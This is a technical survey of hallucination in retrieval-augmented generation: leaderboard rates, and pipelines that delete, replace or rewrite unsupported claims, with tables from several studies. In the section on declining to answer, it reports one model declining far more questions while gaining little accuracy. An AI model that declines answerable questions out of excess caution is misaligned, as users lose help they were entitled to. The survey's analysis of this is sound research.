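### How often current models err

Since 2023, Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate. Each model summarises the same documents, and Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if its own detector scores it below 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 has a hallucination rate of 12.0% on a newer, harder set of about 7,700 documents, according to CodingFleet's round-up of published figures, *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*.

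Claude's 12% hallucination rate includes the detector's false alarms. The detector in the example above would flag 15% of summaries even from a model that never made a mistake. Vectara's detector must therefore have a lower false alarm rate on these documents, but Claude's true hallucination rate could still be well below 12%, or above it if the detector misses many errors.

The ranking covers only summaries. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers explain that summaries are a practical test of faithfulness in RAG because so much labelled data exists for them. Wan and colleagues make the same assumption. Vectara's researchers also introduced a second leaderboard, which covers answers and descriptions of data as well as summaries. It uses FaithJudge, a language model that is given human-labelled examples before it judges a response.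 The rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which are for an older generation of models, run from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen 2.5 72B, with a late-2024 version of GPT-4o at 15.9%.

Some much higher hallucination rates in circulation come from tests that give the model no source to work from. CodingFleet also lists a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, taken from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did not get right on that test, it answered 86% wrongly rather than declining to answer.

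Leaderboards count a response as faulty if any part of it is, but a refinement pipeline checks each sentence or claim, and errors are much rarer at that level. In the responses that Mulakkayala and colleagues checked, 81% contained an error, but only 17% of the claims did. If the same ratio held for a model with faults in 12% of its responses, roughly 2.6% of its claims would be faulty. The detector in the example would then have a precision of about 13%, so roughly seven of every eight claims it sent to the critic would be sound. This is a rough estimate, and many systems make far more mistakes. In the worst combination of model and question set that Pham and colleagues tested, 40% of the sentences the model composed itself lacked support, which would raise the same detector's precision to about 80%.

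## Repairing answers: deleting, replacing and rewriting

A verifier's false alarm harms an answer only if an editor acts on it. Wan and colleagues' test on long-form answers can't show how often that happened, but two other studies from 2026 followed individual claims through repair. One compared three kinds of repair on the same texts. In the other, people checked what happened to each claim that a verifier had rejected.

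### Three repairs of one claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared each of their 916 flagged RAGTruth responses with three other versions of it. These versions differed only in how a program treated the 3,014 claims, out of 7,926, that the verifier had scored below 0.5.

The simplest repair deletes every flagged claim. The second replaces the claim with the fragment of the source that shares the most wording with it. The third uses Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to rewrite the claim. Before accepting any new text, the program checks that it contains no number, date or name that isn't in the source, and the verifier then scores it again. If a rewrite fails these checks, the program tries a source fragment instead, and if that fails too, it deletes the claim.

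One claim in a summary combined an arrest date that was not in the source with a possible prison sentence that was:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Original claim | She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. |
| Deletion | (nothing) |
| Replacement | She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison. |
| Rewriting | She could face 15 years in prison. |

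Deletion removes the prison sentence along with the date, partly because the program that split the response into claims put both facts in one claim. If they had been separate claims, deletion would have kept the supported one.

Rewriting also worked well on an answer that explained how to change a browser setting. One step was to scroll down to the "Default browser" section, which is named "Web browser" in the source. The rewrite corrected the name and left the instruction readable.

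Replacement can fail badly by changing the subject. In a description of a restaurant, the flagged claim was that the ambiance was classy and casual. The program replaced it with a sentence copied from the source, a complaint that the menu was too scattered and overwhelming. A copied sentence easily passes a check for support, and the procedure doesn't check whether the new text is about the same thing as the old.

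### Fewer errors or more text

Three language models judged whether each version still contained anything unsupported. The table omits Gemma 2 27B, which rejected more than 94% of the responses in every version but ranked the four versions in the same order as the other two judges.

| | Original | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
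| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

Deletion lowered the share of faulty responses most and kept the least text, and rewriting did the reverse. As measured with Qwen, the share fell by about 1.1 points for each percent of text that deletion removed, and by about 1.4 points for rewriting. This ratio favours rewriting, but any text counts as kept, including sentences like the one about the menu.

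The repairs are named for what the program tries first, not what it does most often. The rewriting version aims to save flagged claims, but it deleted 1,642 of them, more than half. For the rest, it accepted 913 rewrites and 459 source fragments.

More than half of the responses still counted as faulty after the program had deleted every flagged claim, because the verifier had missed about one faulty claim in seven and the judges were strict. Before any repair, Qwen rejected 74% of the responses that people had marked as clean. The ranking of the repair methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

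*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a small human evaluation of repaired text. Llama 2 7B revised its own RAGTruth responses using feedback from a detector that reads the model's internal activity. Two annotators found errors in 32 of 45 original responses. After revision, 28 were still faulty when the feedback only indicated that the response contained an error, and 25 were still faulty when it also identified the suspect words and explained them. This fits the finding on summaries that specific critiques help an editor, but most of the faulty responses stayed faulty. A current model would probably do better than Llama 2 7B.

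### Deletion taken to its limit

Deletion can reduce the share of faulty responses to any chosen level. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a method that sets a target in advance, such as 95% of answers containing only supported claims. The method scores each claim by how closely a retrieved passage matches both the claim and the question, and deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. It uses a set of answers with labelled claims to work out how high the threshold must be to meet the target.

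With two models and three sets of questions, the method met its target of 95% fully supported answers every time, compared with 56–76% before filtering. But only 4–31% of the claims survived, and 49–90% of the answers ended up empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. In the most extreme case, 96.4% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to real search queries counted as fully supported, but fewer than one in ten of its answers still contained any claims, and 72% of those were fully supported.

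The small calibration set made the threshold especially strict. For n labelled answers and a tolerated error rate α, the standard procedure finds the threshold each answer would need, sorts these from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Rehman and Yeh used 30 labelled answers at a time with α = 0.05, which gives ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the worst answer in each calibration set determined the threshold. A larger set would make the method less dependent on one answer, but the scores would still measure similarity of topic, which is a poor guide to whether a passage supports a claim.

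The threshold also transfers poorly. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a threshold calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 could miss its target on claims written by other models, most clearly in mathematics. There is therefore little reason to expect that such a filter, calibrated on summaries, would keep its guarantee on answers.

### Summaries and answers compared

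Nearly two thirds of the responses in the RAGTruth experiment were descriptions of structured data, so the overall results say little about summaries or answers. These are the separate figures, with Qwen as the judge:

| | Summaries (204) | Answers (134) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 34.3% | 49.6% |
| Judged faulty, original | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Judged faulty after deletion | 40.7% | 38.8% |
| Judged faulty after rewriting | 47.5% | 53.0% |
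| Text kept after rewriting | 89.5% | 79.6% |

Deletion worked about equally well on summaries and answers, lowering the share of faulty texts by 48.0 and 48.5 percentage points respectively. We should expect this, because deletion needs nothing from the source. Rewriting lowered the share by 41.2 points for summaries but only 34.3 for answers, and it kept about ten percentage points less of the text in answers than in summaries.

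The direction of the 6.9-point difference between the two reductions fits the argument that a summary's source usually contains the correct wording while retrieved passages may not. But with only 134 answers, the difference is weak evidence. Its 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way even if no repair ever turned a sound text into a faulty one.

The difference in text kept looks more solid, although the verifier accounts for some of it. The verifier flagged 49.6% of the claims in answers, compared with 34.3% in summaries, so the program had more to rewrite or delete. Rewriting removed about 10.5% of the text in summaries. At the same rate per flagged claim, it would have removed about 15% of the text in answers, but it removed 20.4%. The higher flag rate therefore explains roughly half of the gap. The rest might reflect passages with less information for the editor to use,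 longer claims, or sentences that the program split badly.

These results support limited transfer from summarisation to question answering. Pipelines that delete unsupported claims seem to reduce judged errors as much in answers as in summaries, but those that try to save the claims seem to preserve less of an answer than of a summary.

### Edits to responses that people had marked as clean

Annotators found nothing unsupported in 176 of the 916 responses, but the pipeline still edited 83.5% of these. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims per edited response. Across all 176, deletion kept only 74.6% of the text, while rewriting kept 90.0%.

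The verifier's false alarms largely explain this high share. Responses contain about 8.7 claims on average, and the verifier wrongly flagged 27% of sound claims. If those errors were independent, a clean response of average length would have about a 6% chance (0.73^8.7) of being left unedited. More clean responses than that went unedited, perhaps because they were shorter or because false alarms tend to cluster. Under the same assumption, a verifier that wrongly flagged only 5% of sound claims would still lead to edits in about 36% of clean responses of this length.

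Some of these edits may have been justified, because RAGTruth's annotators missed errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find test-set responses whose labels looked doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed all 1,546 of them. They found unsupported text in 676 responses that had no marked error, nearly four in ten of the responses that had counted as clean. The missed errors were often small. For example, one source reported 100 people ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response gave the figures as 100 passengers and 5 crew.

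If the same proportion of the 176 responses contained hidden errors, about 68 would be faulty. The pipeline edited 147, so it would have removed or changed text in at least 79 sound responses. The true number could be lower, because hidden errors are probably more common among these 176, which a detector had flagged as suspicious. Mulakkayala and colleagues rightly decline to say how many of the edits did damage.

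### Correcting answers about heart disease

The second study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), did check each edit. It used 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. Most of the questions described a patient and asked how the guideline applied.

GPT-5.4 first wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims. For each general medical claim, the program retrieved five passages from the guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then used GPT-4.1-mini's reasons to fix the refuted claims, and the checking began again. The loop stopped when GPT-4.1-mini refuted no claims or after three corrections. The researchers ran the whole process three times with each of four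 retrieval setups, which produced 1,920 final answers.

This loop differs from the recipe in two ways that should make repair easier and safer. The writer had no passages and worked from memory, and many of its errors were slightly wrong thresholds or recommendations that the guideline could correct. The loop also left unverifiable claims alone, whereas the recipe sends every unsupported sentence to the critic.

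The verifier refuted claims 606 times in its first checks. The auditors grouped repeats, which left 160 distinct claims, and a practising doctor confirmed which were real errors. The table shows what the loop did to these claims. "Correct elsewhere" means that another medical source supported the claim and the guidelines did not directly contradict it. "Other version" means that the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

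| Outcome | Real errors | Correct claims | Correct elsewhere | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the end | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong by the correction | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still refuted at the end | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The loop fully corrected 38 of the 59 real errors. It also turned 15 correct claims into errors and weakened 28 claims that were correct or medically defensible. Eleven of those 28 were supported by another medical source but not by the guidelines the program could search. The loop made them vaguer until they passed the verifier, which is usually safe but gives the reader less information. The same could happen to the sentence about acoustic sensors in the bridge answer.

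The loop fixed more than it broke. Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error. That figure is too low because it is based only on the 49 genuine errors that the verifier still refuted at the end. In a blind review of 100 claims that the verifier accepted, the doctor found five wrong. After correcting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 of 14,274, with a plausible range from 95 to 963. If each of the 450 were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one.

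Corrections had introduced 17 of those 49 errors, and another 26 were original errors that the loop had failed to fix. The verifier was still refuting 27 claims that had been correct all along.

### Failures of the verifier and of the editor

Corrections made 19 claims wrong in the cardiology study. In 15 of these cases, the error began with the verifier, which had refuted a correct claim. The editor was then given a plausible reason to fix a fault that did not exist, and it sometimes made the change. The recipe's critic has much the same problem because it cannot reject a flag.

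The verifier is also largely responsible for the weakened claims. It could have labelled the defensible ones unverifiable, and the editor would then have left them unchanged. It missed errors too, catching only 36–41% of the 59 real ones in a typical single run. More rounds of correction can't fix these problems, because the same verifier determines when the loop ends.

Checking refutations with a second model would help somewhat. GPT-5.4 checked all 606 against the same passages. If the loop had acted only when both models refuted a claim, the share of justified refutations would have risen from 47% to 61%, but the loop would have missed 50 of the 284 justified ones. It would also have left alone 45% of the claims that corrections made wrong. GPT-5.4 refuted the other 55% too, so agreement between detectors, which the recipe's debate aims for, would not prevent all of this damage.

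When the flag is right but the repair is wrong, the failure lies in the editing step. In the cardiology study, the editor replaced one error with another in four of the 59 cases. In the RAGTruth experiment, rewriting instead of deleting left 99 more responses faulty with Qwen as the judge and 48 more with Llama. All the new text in those responses had passed the verifier's second check, so the verifier was also partly responsible. The misplaced sentence about the menu was an editing failure that no check for support would catch.

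An editor can also damage parts of the text that nobody criticised. The RAGTruth pipeline limits this risk by changing only the flagged claims, but the recipe's editor returns a new version of the whole answer, so it can change any part.

Evidence on longer texts suggests that revision can damage content that was already there. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five research agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents revised their reports after feedback from a simulated user and made more than 90% of the requested changes. But when the feedback asked for a change to the content, they lost or weakened an average of 31% of the points their reports had covered, compared with 21% when it asked only for a change to the format.

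When a separate model, chosen for its ability to follow instructions, made the revisions, the losses after content feedback fell from 30% to 11% for one agent and from 26% to 10% for another. However, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell further with the separate editor than without it. The requests were for new material or a different layout, which is harder than removing a few unsupported statements from a five-sentence answer. The agents also did less damage when the feedback listed several problems at once. This is mildly encouraging for the recipe, because its editor receives all the critiques together.

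## Completeness: what a faithful answer can still lack

The recipe looks only for unsupported statements, so it can improve an answer much only if those are the main problem. Many long answers instead leave out something the question asked for. An editor that deletes unsupported statements cannot add the missing information, and its deletions may create new gaps.

### Fully supported and no use

Suppose someone asks, "Can I still eat a potato that has turned green?" The search returns two passages on what light does to potatoes, and a model writes:

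> Light makes potatoes produce chlorophyll, which turns them green. It also makes them produce solanine, a bitter toxin. You can eat the potato if you cut away the green parts and the rest doesn't taste bitter.

Only the last sentence answers the question of whether to eat the potato, and neither passage contains that information. Once an editor deletes the sentence, the passages support the rest of the answer, but the rest doesn't answer the question.

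For a question with several parts, we can define an answer's coverage as the share of those parts it addresses. Deleting a sentence from the answer can raise its average support but never its coverage.

### What experts found wrong

To find out which faults matter in long answers, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) collected 698 recent questions in seven fields, from physics to law, from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They paired the highest-voted answer to each question with one by GPT-4. People with degrees in the field then marked the faulty parts and sorted them into five types: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, incompleteness, and unhelpful references, which include examples and analogies as well as links. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, has about 1,800 marked spans.

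Both sets of answers scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness and references. For example, one Reddit user explained that a trademark protects a brand's logo and a copyright protects content, and used a rock band to illustrate the difference. The expert objected that copyright covers far more than music and lyrics. There is no reason to expect a faithfulness detector to flag such an omission.

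GPT-4 wrote its answers without retrieved passages, so the high factuality scores indicate that its statements were mostly true but don't measure whether a set of passages would have supported them. The prompt also included an instruction to match the length of the Reddit answer, and answers averaged about 100 words, so some of the missing information may not have fitted.

Gaps like these should be easier to fill with retrieved passages, at least for narrow questions. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested search methods on questions about UK public health guidance. A language model had written each question from a single extract, and the best method put that extract among its first ten results for 99% of the questions. If an answer to such a question is incomplete, the missing information is probably in the passages, where an editor could find it.

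Broader questions remain difficult for newer models. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. Each question has a checklist of facts that a complete answer should contain. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Some of the shortfall comes from models failing to recognise what is in the photograph, since they all did better when the question named it.

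The assumption that unsupported statements are the main fault therefore looks weak for the "why" and "how" questions on "Explain Like I'm Five", which supplied most of the data for testing the recipe on answers. It may hold better for narrow questions, where there is less to leave out.

### Refinement that adds content

Sachdeva and colleagues also built a pipeline, Error-Informed Refinement, to fill such gaps. Like DCR, it uses one model to criticise the text and another to revise it, but its critic looks for missing information. The critic is a version of Llama 2 13B trained on about 460 of the annotated answers. It reads the question and answer, labels each sentence complete or incomplete, and explains what the incomplete ones lack.

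In about 20% of test answers, the feedback model made up web references. A program therefore samples 20 versions of the feedback and keeps those with the most common sequence of labels. From these, it picks the version whose explanations share the most words with the others, on the theory that an invented reference is unlikely to appear in many versions. This halved the share of answers with made-up references. A second model, the chat version of Llama 2 13B, then rewrites the answer using the chosen feedback.

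The table shows the percentage of answers in which TIGERScore, a model trained to find errors, found at least one. ASQA consists of ambiguous questions whose answers must cover several interpretations. In the "generic request" column, the second model received only a stock instruction to make the answer more complete and accurate.

| Dataset | Original | Generic request | Error-Informed Refinement |
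|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 19.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ASQA | 34.8 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| ELI5 | 22.9 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

The generic request alone achieved 88% to 97% of the full method's reduction. The generic request and the full method differ by one answer on HaluQuestQA, where the test set has only 51 answers and the percentages are averages over three runs.

This may be because the feedback was often wrong. The feedback model marked exactly the same sentences as the experts in only 37% of cases, and something unrelated in 39%. It still did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, which matched the experts exactly in 25% of cases without training. Completeness errors are also hard to locate in principle, because the fault is a missing sentence.

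Annotators preferred the refined answer to the original in 92% of comparisons on HaluQuestQA, 60% on ASQA and 100% on ELI5, or about 84% on average. Completeness was evidently not the only reason, since they judged the refined answer more comprehensive in only 62% of comparisons on ELI5 and 18% on ASQA. They did not compare refined answers with those from the generic request, so their preferences don't show whether the feedback model was worth training.

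The main difficulty for retrieval-augmented answers is that Llama 2 generated the new content from memory, and the evaluation did not check it against retrieved passages.

### Filling gaps from the passages

The recipe's editor has instructions to change as little as possible, while Error-Informed Refinement depends on additions. If they run in sequence, the second could undo the first's work. If the recipe ran first on the potato answer, it would delete the advice about cutting away the green parts. The completeness step would then detect the gap and restore the advice from memory, and another round of the recipe would delete it again.

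A related conflict arises in training. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that teaches a model when to rely on retrieved passages and when to rely on its own knowledge. This training may lead to more incomplete answers, such as "First" instead of "First Lady of the United States", so TRACE also trains for completeness as a separate goal.

One pipeline could aim for both faithfulness and completeness if it took additions only from the retrieved passages. It would need to check whether the answer addresses each part of the question, as well as whether the passages support each sentence of the answer. If the answer missed a part that the passages covered, the editor could add it. If the passages didn't cover that part, the pipeline would have to search again.

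In *RAGentA*, Besrour, He and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering system that checks whether its answers are complete. After the system filters the retrieved documents and writes an answer with citations, a reviser splits the question into parts and labels each as fully answered, partially answered or not answered. For each gap, it writes a follow-up question, searches for documents that the first search did not return, and merges what it finds into the answer.

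Besrour and colleagues compared the system with ordinary RAG on 500 artificial questions. Faithfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.636 to 0.704. Correctness, which combines coverage with relevance on a scale from −1 to 2, rose only from 0.826 to 0.835. The faithfulness gain is about 3% of its scale's range, and the correctness gain is 0.3%. The paper reports them as gains of 10.7% and 1.1% over ordinary RAG, but such percentages mean little on scales that include negative numbers.

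The first search found only 56.5% of the relevant documents, so there should have been many gaps for the completeness check to find. But Besrour and colleagues conclude that the second search adds little at present, and suggest filtering its documents as strictly as those from the first. The citations and the document filter may account for most of the faithfulness gain, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from the reviser's. The model used for every step, Falcon 3 10B, was also small even for 2025. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against searching again.

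### A benchmark that rejects evasive answers

A faithfulness score can also penalise answers that avoid the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,719 requests, each with a document that contains what a model needs to respond. The requests include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks. Language models judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and separately whether the response addresses the request. A response that fails either test counts as inaccurate.

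One of their examples asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", is fully grounded but is disqualified because it gives no reason. The potato answer fails because one of its claims is unsupported. Deleting that claim would not help under this rule, because the edited version doesn't answer the question and should also fail.

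In practice, the edited version might pass. The first version of the benchmark disqualified a response only if all three judges found a major problem in it, and this lowered models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The published error rates suggest that each judge alone missed 63% to 81% of the responses that people had marked as unresponsive. The rule therefore catches blatant evasion but could easily miss an answer that has lost one of its two parts.

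The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, keeps the requests and the rule but replaces the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first, 69.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The leading model still failed on nearly a quarter of requests that it could have met from the document alone.

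### When to decline

Declining to answer is wrong on FACTS Grounding because the document always contains enough information for a response. In retrieval-augmented question answering, declining is reasonable when the passages lack the information and another search doesn't find it. Even then, an editor should usually decline only the part of the question that the passages don't cover. For the bridge question, it could keep the explanation of why hangers crack and add that the sources don't cover how engineers detect the damage.

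Whether a system should decline to answer or make a plausible but unsupported claim depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how harmful an error would be. On the correctness scale of Besrour and colleagues, "I don't know" scores 0, a useful answer scores at least 1, and a response that misses the question scores −1. If a guess will score either 1 or −1, its expected score is higher than that of declining when it has more than a 50% chance of being useful.

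GAMUT penalises errors more heavily. For checks of equal importance, its score is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C),

where M is the number of checks the answer meets, P the number it partly meets, S the number it misses and C the number it contradicts. Suppose an answer meets six of ten checks and misses four. Its score is 0.60. Adding a claim that meets a seventh check raises the score to 0.70, but a claim that contradicts that check lowers it to 4/11, or 0.36. The claim is worth adding only if it has at least a 70% chance of being right.

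The recipe doesn't estimate how likely an unsupported claim is to be true, so it treats one that is almost certainly true the same as a wild guess. This is appropriate if the user wants only what the sources contain, as a lawyer checking a contract might. Someone deciding whether to eat a potato would probably benefit more from seeing the claim with a note that the sources don't confirm it.

A model that declines more questions does not necessarily answer the rest much more accurately. In the short-answer search test that Cheng and colleagues ran, Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of the questions and got 87.6% of the rest right, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined 16.9% and got 88.2% of the rest right. Different models know different things, so this is a loose comparison, but Claude's extra caution seems to have improved its accuracy only slightly while leaving many more questions unanswered.

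Some questions rest on a false assumption that the response should correct. In HaluQuestQA, this was true of about 40% of the questions on technology and economics. A faithful answer can leave the assumption uncorrected, and so can a refusal to answer.

An editor that honestly declines to answer may score no higher on the recipe's main measure for doing so. MiniCheck would probably give a low score to a sentence saying that the passages don't cover crack detection, because no retrieved passage states this. The bridge answer would then score about 67, the same as with the unsupported claim about sensors. Deleting that claim without admitting the gap would score 96. One judging prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested avoids this problem by not requiring support for disclaimers.

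## Other refinement methods tried on more than one task

Several other refinement methods have results on more than one task, and their papers often present this as generality, which can mean three different things. Researchers may rebuild a procedure for each task, with new prompts or training data. They may reuse a component trained for one job, such as a critic, in another. Or they may run a finished pipeline on a new task unchanged. Success after rebuilding shows that an idea is widely useful, but someone with a pipeline tuned on summaries wants to know how it performs without rebuilding. The test of MAMM-Refine on long-form answers was close to an unchanged pipeline, although the prompts that mention a summary presumably changed.

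### Procedures rebuilt for each task

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, write feedback on the draft and revise it, for up to four rounds. The method needs no training, but each task has its own prompts with worked examples. They tested it on seven tasks: continuing a conversation, speeding up code, making code readable, solving maths problems, reversing the sentiment of a text, inventing acronyms, and writing a sentence that includes 20 to 30 given words.

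With GPT-4, the gains ranged from 0.2 points on maths to 49.2 on conversation, which was scored by how often a judge preferred the reply. None of the tasks involved summarising a document or answering from evidence, and none of the scores measured faithfulness, so the results are weak evidence about whether refinement removes unsupported statements.

ChatGPT scored higher with specific feedback than with generic feedback or none on both tasks, but the gap was much larger on sentiment reversal than on code optimisation. On sentiment reversal, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. On code optimisation, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

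In *LLMRefine*, Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) tested refinement on translations, summaries and long-form answers. A trained model lists the location, type and severity of each error, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, revises the text. Because errors differ between tasks, the researchers trained a separate error-finding model for each, using 17,872 annotated summaries and 2,853 annotated answers. The results therefore can't show how an error-finding model trained on summaries would do on answers.

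The table gives scores for ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text's wording follows a reference text.

| What PaLM 2 received | Long-form answers (ASQA) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original text) | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| An instruction to improve the text | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Whether the text contained an error | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| The location, type and severity of each error | 26.1 | 30.5 |

More detailed feedback again helped on both tasks. The gain was much larger on answers, partly because the error-finding model found faults in 937 of 948 answers but in only 166 of 284 summaries. On those 166 summaries, the gain was 2.9 points. ROUGE-L doesn't measure faithfulness, though. An answer can score higher because it covers more of the reference answer, or just because its length is closer to the reference. Translation was the only task where people compared the texts before and after revision.

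One part of LLMRefine did carry over without changes, the rule for deciding whether to keep a revision. The probability of keeping it is

min(1, exp((s′ − s) / (nT))),

where s is the old draft's quality score, s′ is the new draft's, n is a constant, and T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.8 and falls by 10% each round. The rule sometimes keeps a worse draft early on, in case it leads to a better one later. With n = 4, a first revision that lowers the score by one point has a 73% chance of survival, and one that lowers it by five points has a 21% chance.

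Xu and colleagues chose n using translations, but the rule still did better than keeping only improvements, by an average of 0.7 ROUGE-L points on answers and 0.9 on summaries. These gains are small, but they are some evidence that the rule transfers without retuning. A rule like this is probably easier to transfer than a detector because it doesn't encode what an error looks like.

### Searching for evidence before editing

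*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a fixed pipeline for correcting factual errors. A language model turns a finished text into questions. Google finds web pages for each question, and a program picks out the most relevant four-sentence extract. The language model then decides whether the text and the extract give the same answer to the question, and edits the text if they don't.

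Gao and colleagues used the method on answers to factual questions, chains of reasoning, and replies in conversations. They had development examples from all three tasks, so none was strictly held out. None of the tasks involved summaries.

They also recognised that an editor could get a perfect support score by replacing the text with any retrieved document. To prevent this, they measured how much of the original text x survived in the revised text y:

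preservation = max(1 − Lev(x, y) / length(x), 0).

Lev(x, y) is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn x into y. Preservation is 0 if annotators decide that the revision doesn't completely preserve the intent of the original. The overall score is the harmonic mean of preservation and the share of supported sentences.

The 225-character bridge answer shows the difference this makes. The passages support two of its three sentences, so without editing it scores 0.67 for support, 1 for preservation and 0.80 overall. Deleting the sentence about acoustic sensors removes 83 characters, which raises support to 1 but lowers preservation to 0.63 and the overall score to 0.77. If an annotator also noticed that half the question was now unanswered, the overall score would probably be 0. The same deletion, however, raises the MiniCheck score.

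RARR would probably leave the sentence unchanged, because it would search for how engineers detect cracks and most likely find a page about acoustic sensors. The recipe checks only the passages that came with the answer. RARR's approach is more helpful to a reader who wants to know about bridges, but it doesn't test whether the answer is faithful to the sources the writer was given.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, re-ran RARR and compared it with a successor, FIDES. FIDES splits an answer into individual facts, replaces pronouns with names, and searches for each fact, rather than generating questions about the answer. It edits the answer only if the evidence conflicts with it. The table gives the average support, from 0 to 1, for sentences in GPT-3.5's answers.

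| Question set | RARR, before editing | RARR, after editing | FIDES, before editing | FIDES, after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 0.619 | 0.645 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| Mintaka | 0.539 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.684 |
| Natural Questions | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.665 | 0.681 |

RARR's edits raised support on all three question sets. But on each set, support was higher with FIDES before editing than with RARR after editing, so finding better evidence helped more than editing did. When a retrieval-augmented answer has a low score, the passages may be at fault, and another search might help more than a better editor. However, the second search in RAGentA added little.

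Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, applied RARR's style of editing in the opposite direction, to news summaries. Two models from different companies judge each claim against the article, Wikipedia and the open web, and a third model makes small edits to claims the evidence contradicts. Xie and Ni report that this improved factual consistency and preserved the summaries' meaning. The test summaries contained small planted changes, which may be easier to undo than natural errors. The extra sources also change the standard, because a correct date from Wikipedia could pass even if the article never mentions it.

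### General-purpose critics on factual errors

Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether critics trained to comment on the overall quality of a response could be reused for factual consistency. They replaced the critic in DCR with each of three such models, Shepherd, UltraCM and SelFee. Shepherd's developers had not released their model, so Wadhwa and colleagues used a version others had trained on the same data.

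The table shows the gains over the original summaries. "Trained for DCR" is the critic that learned from GPT-4's critiques of factual errors.

| Critic | Editor | Interviews, AlignScore | Interviews, Likert | UltraChat, AlignScore | UltraChat, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd | GPT-4 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| UltraCM | GPT-4 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| SelFee 13B | GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
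| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Shepherd | Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| UltraCM | Llama 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SelFee 13B | Llama 3 8B | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | Llama 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained for DCR | Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

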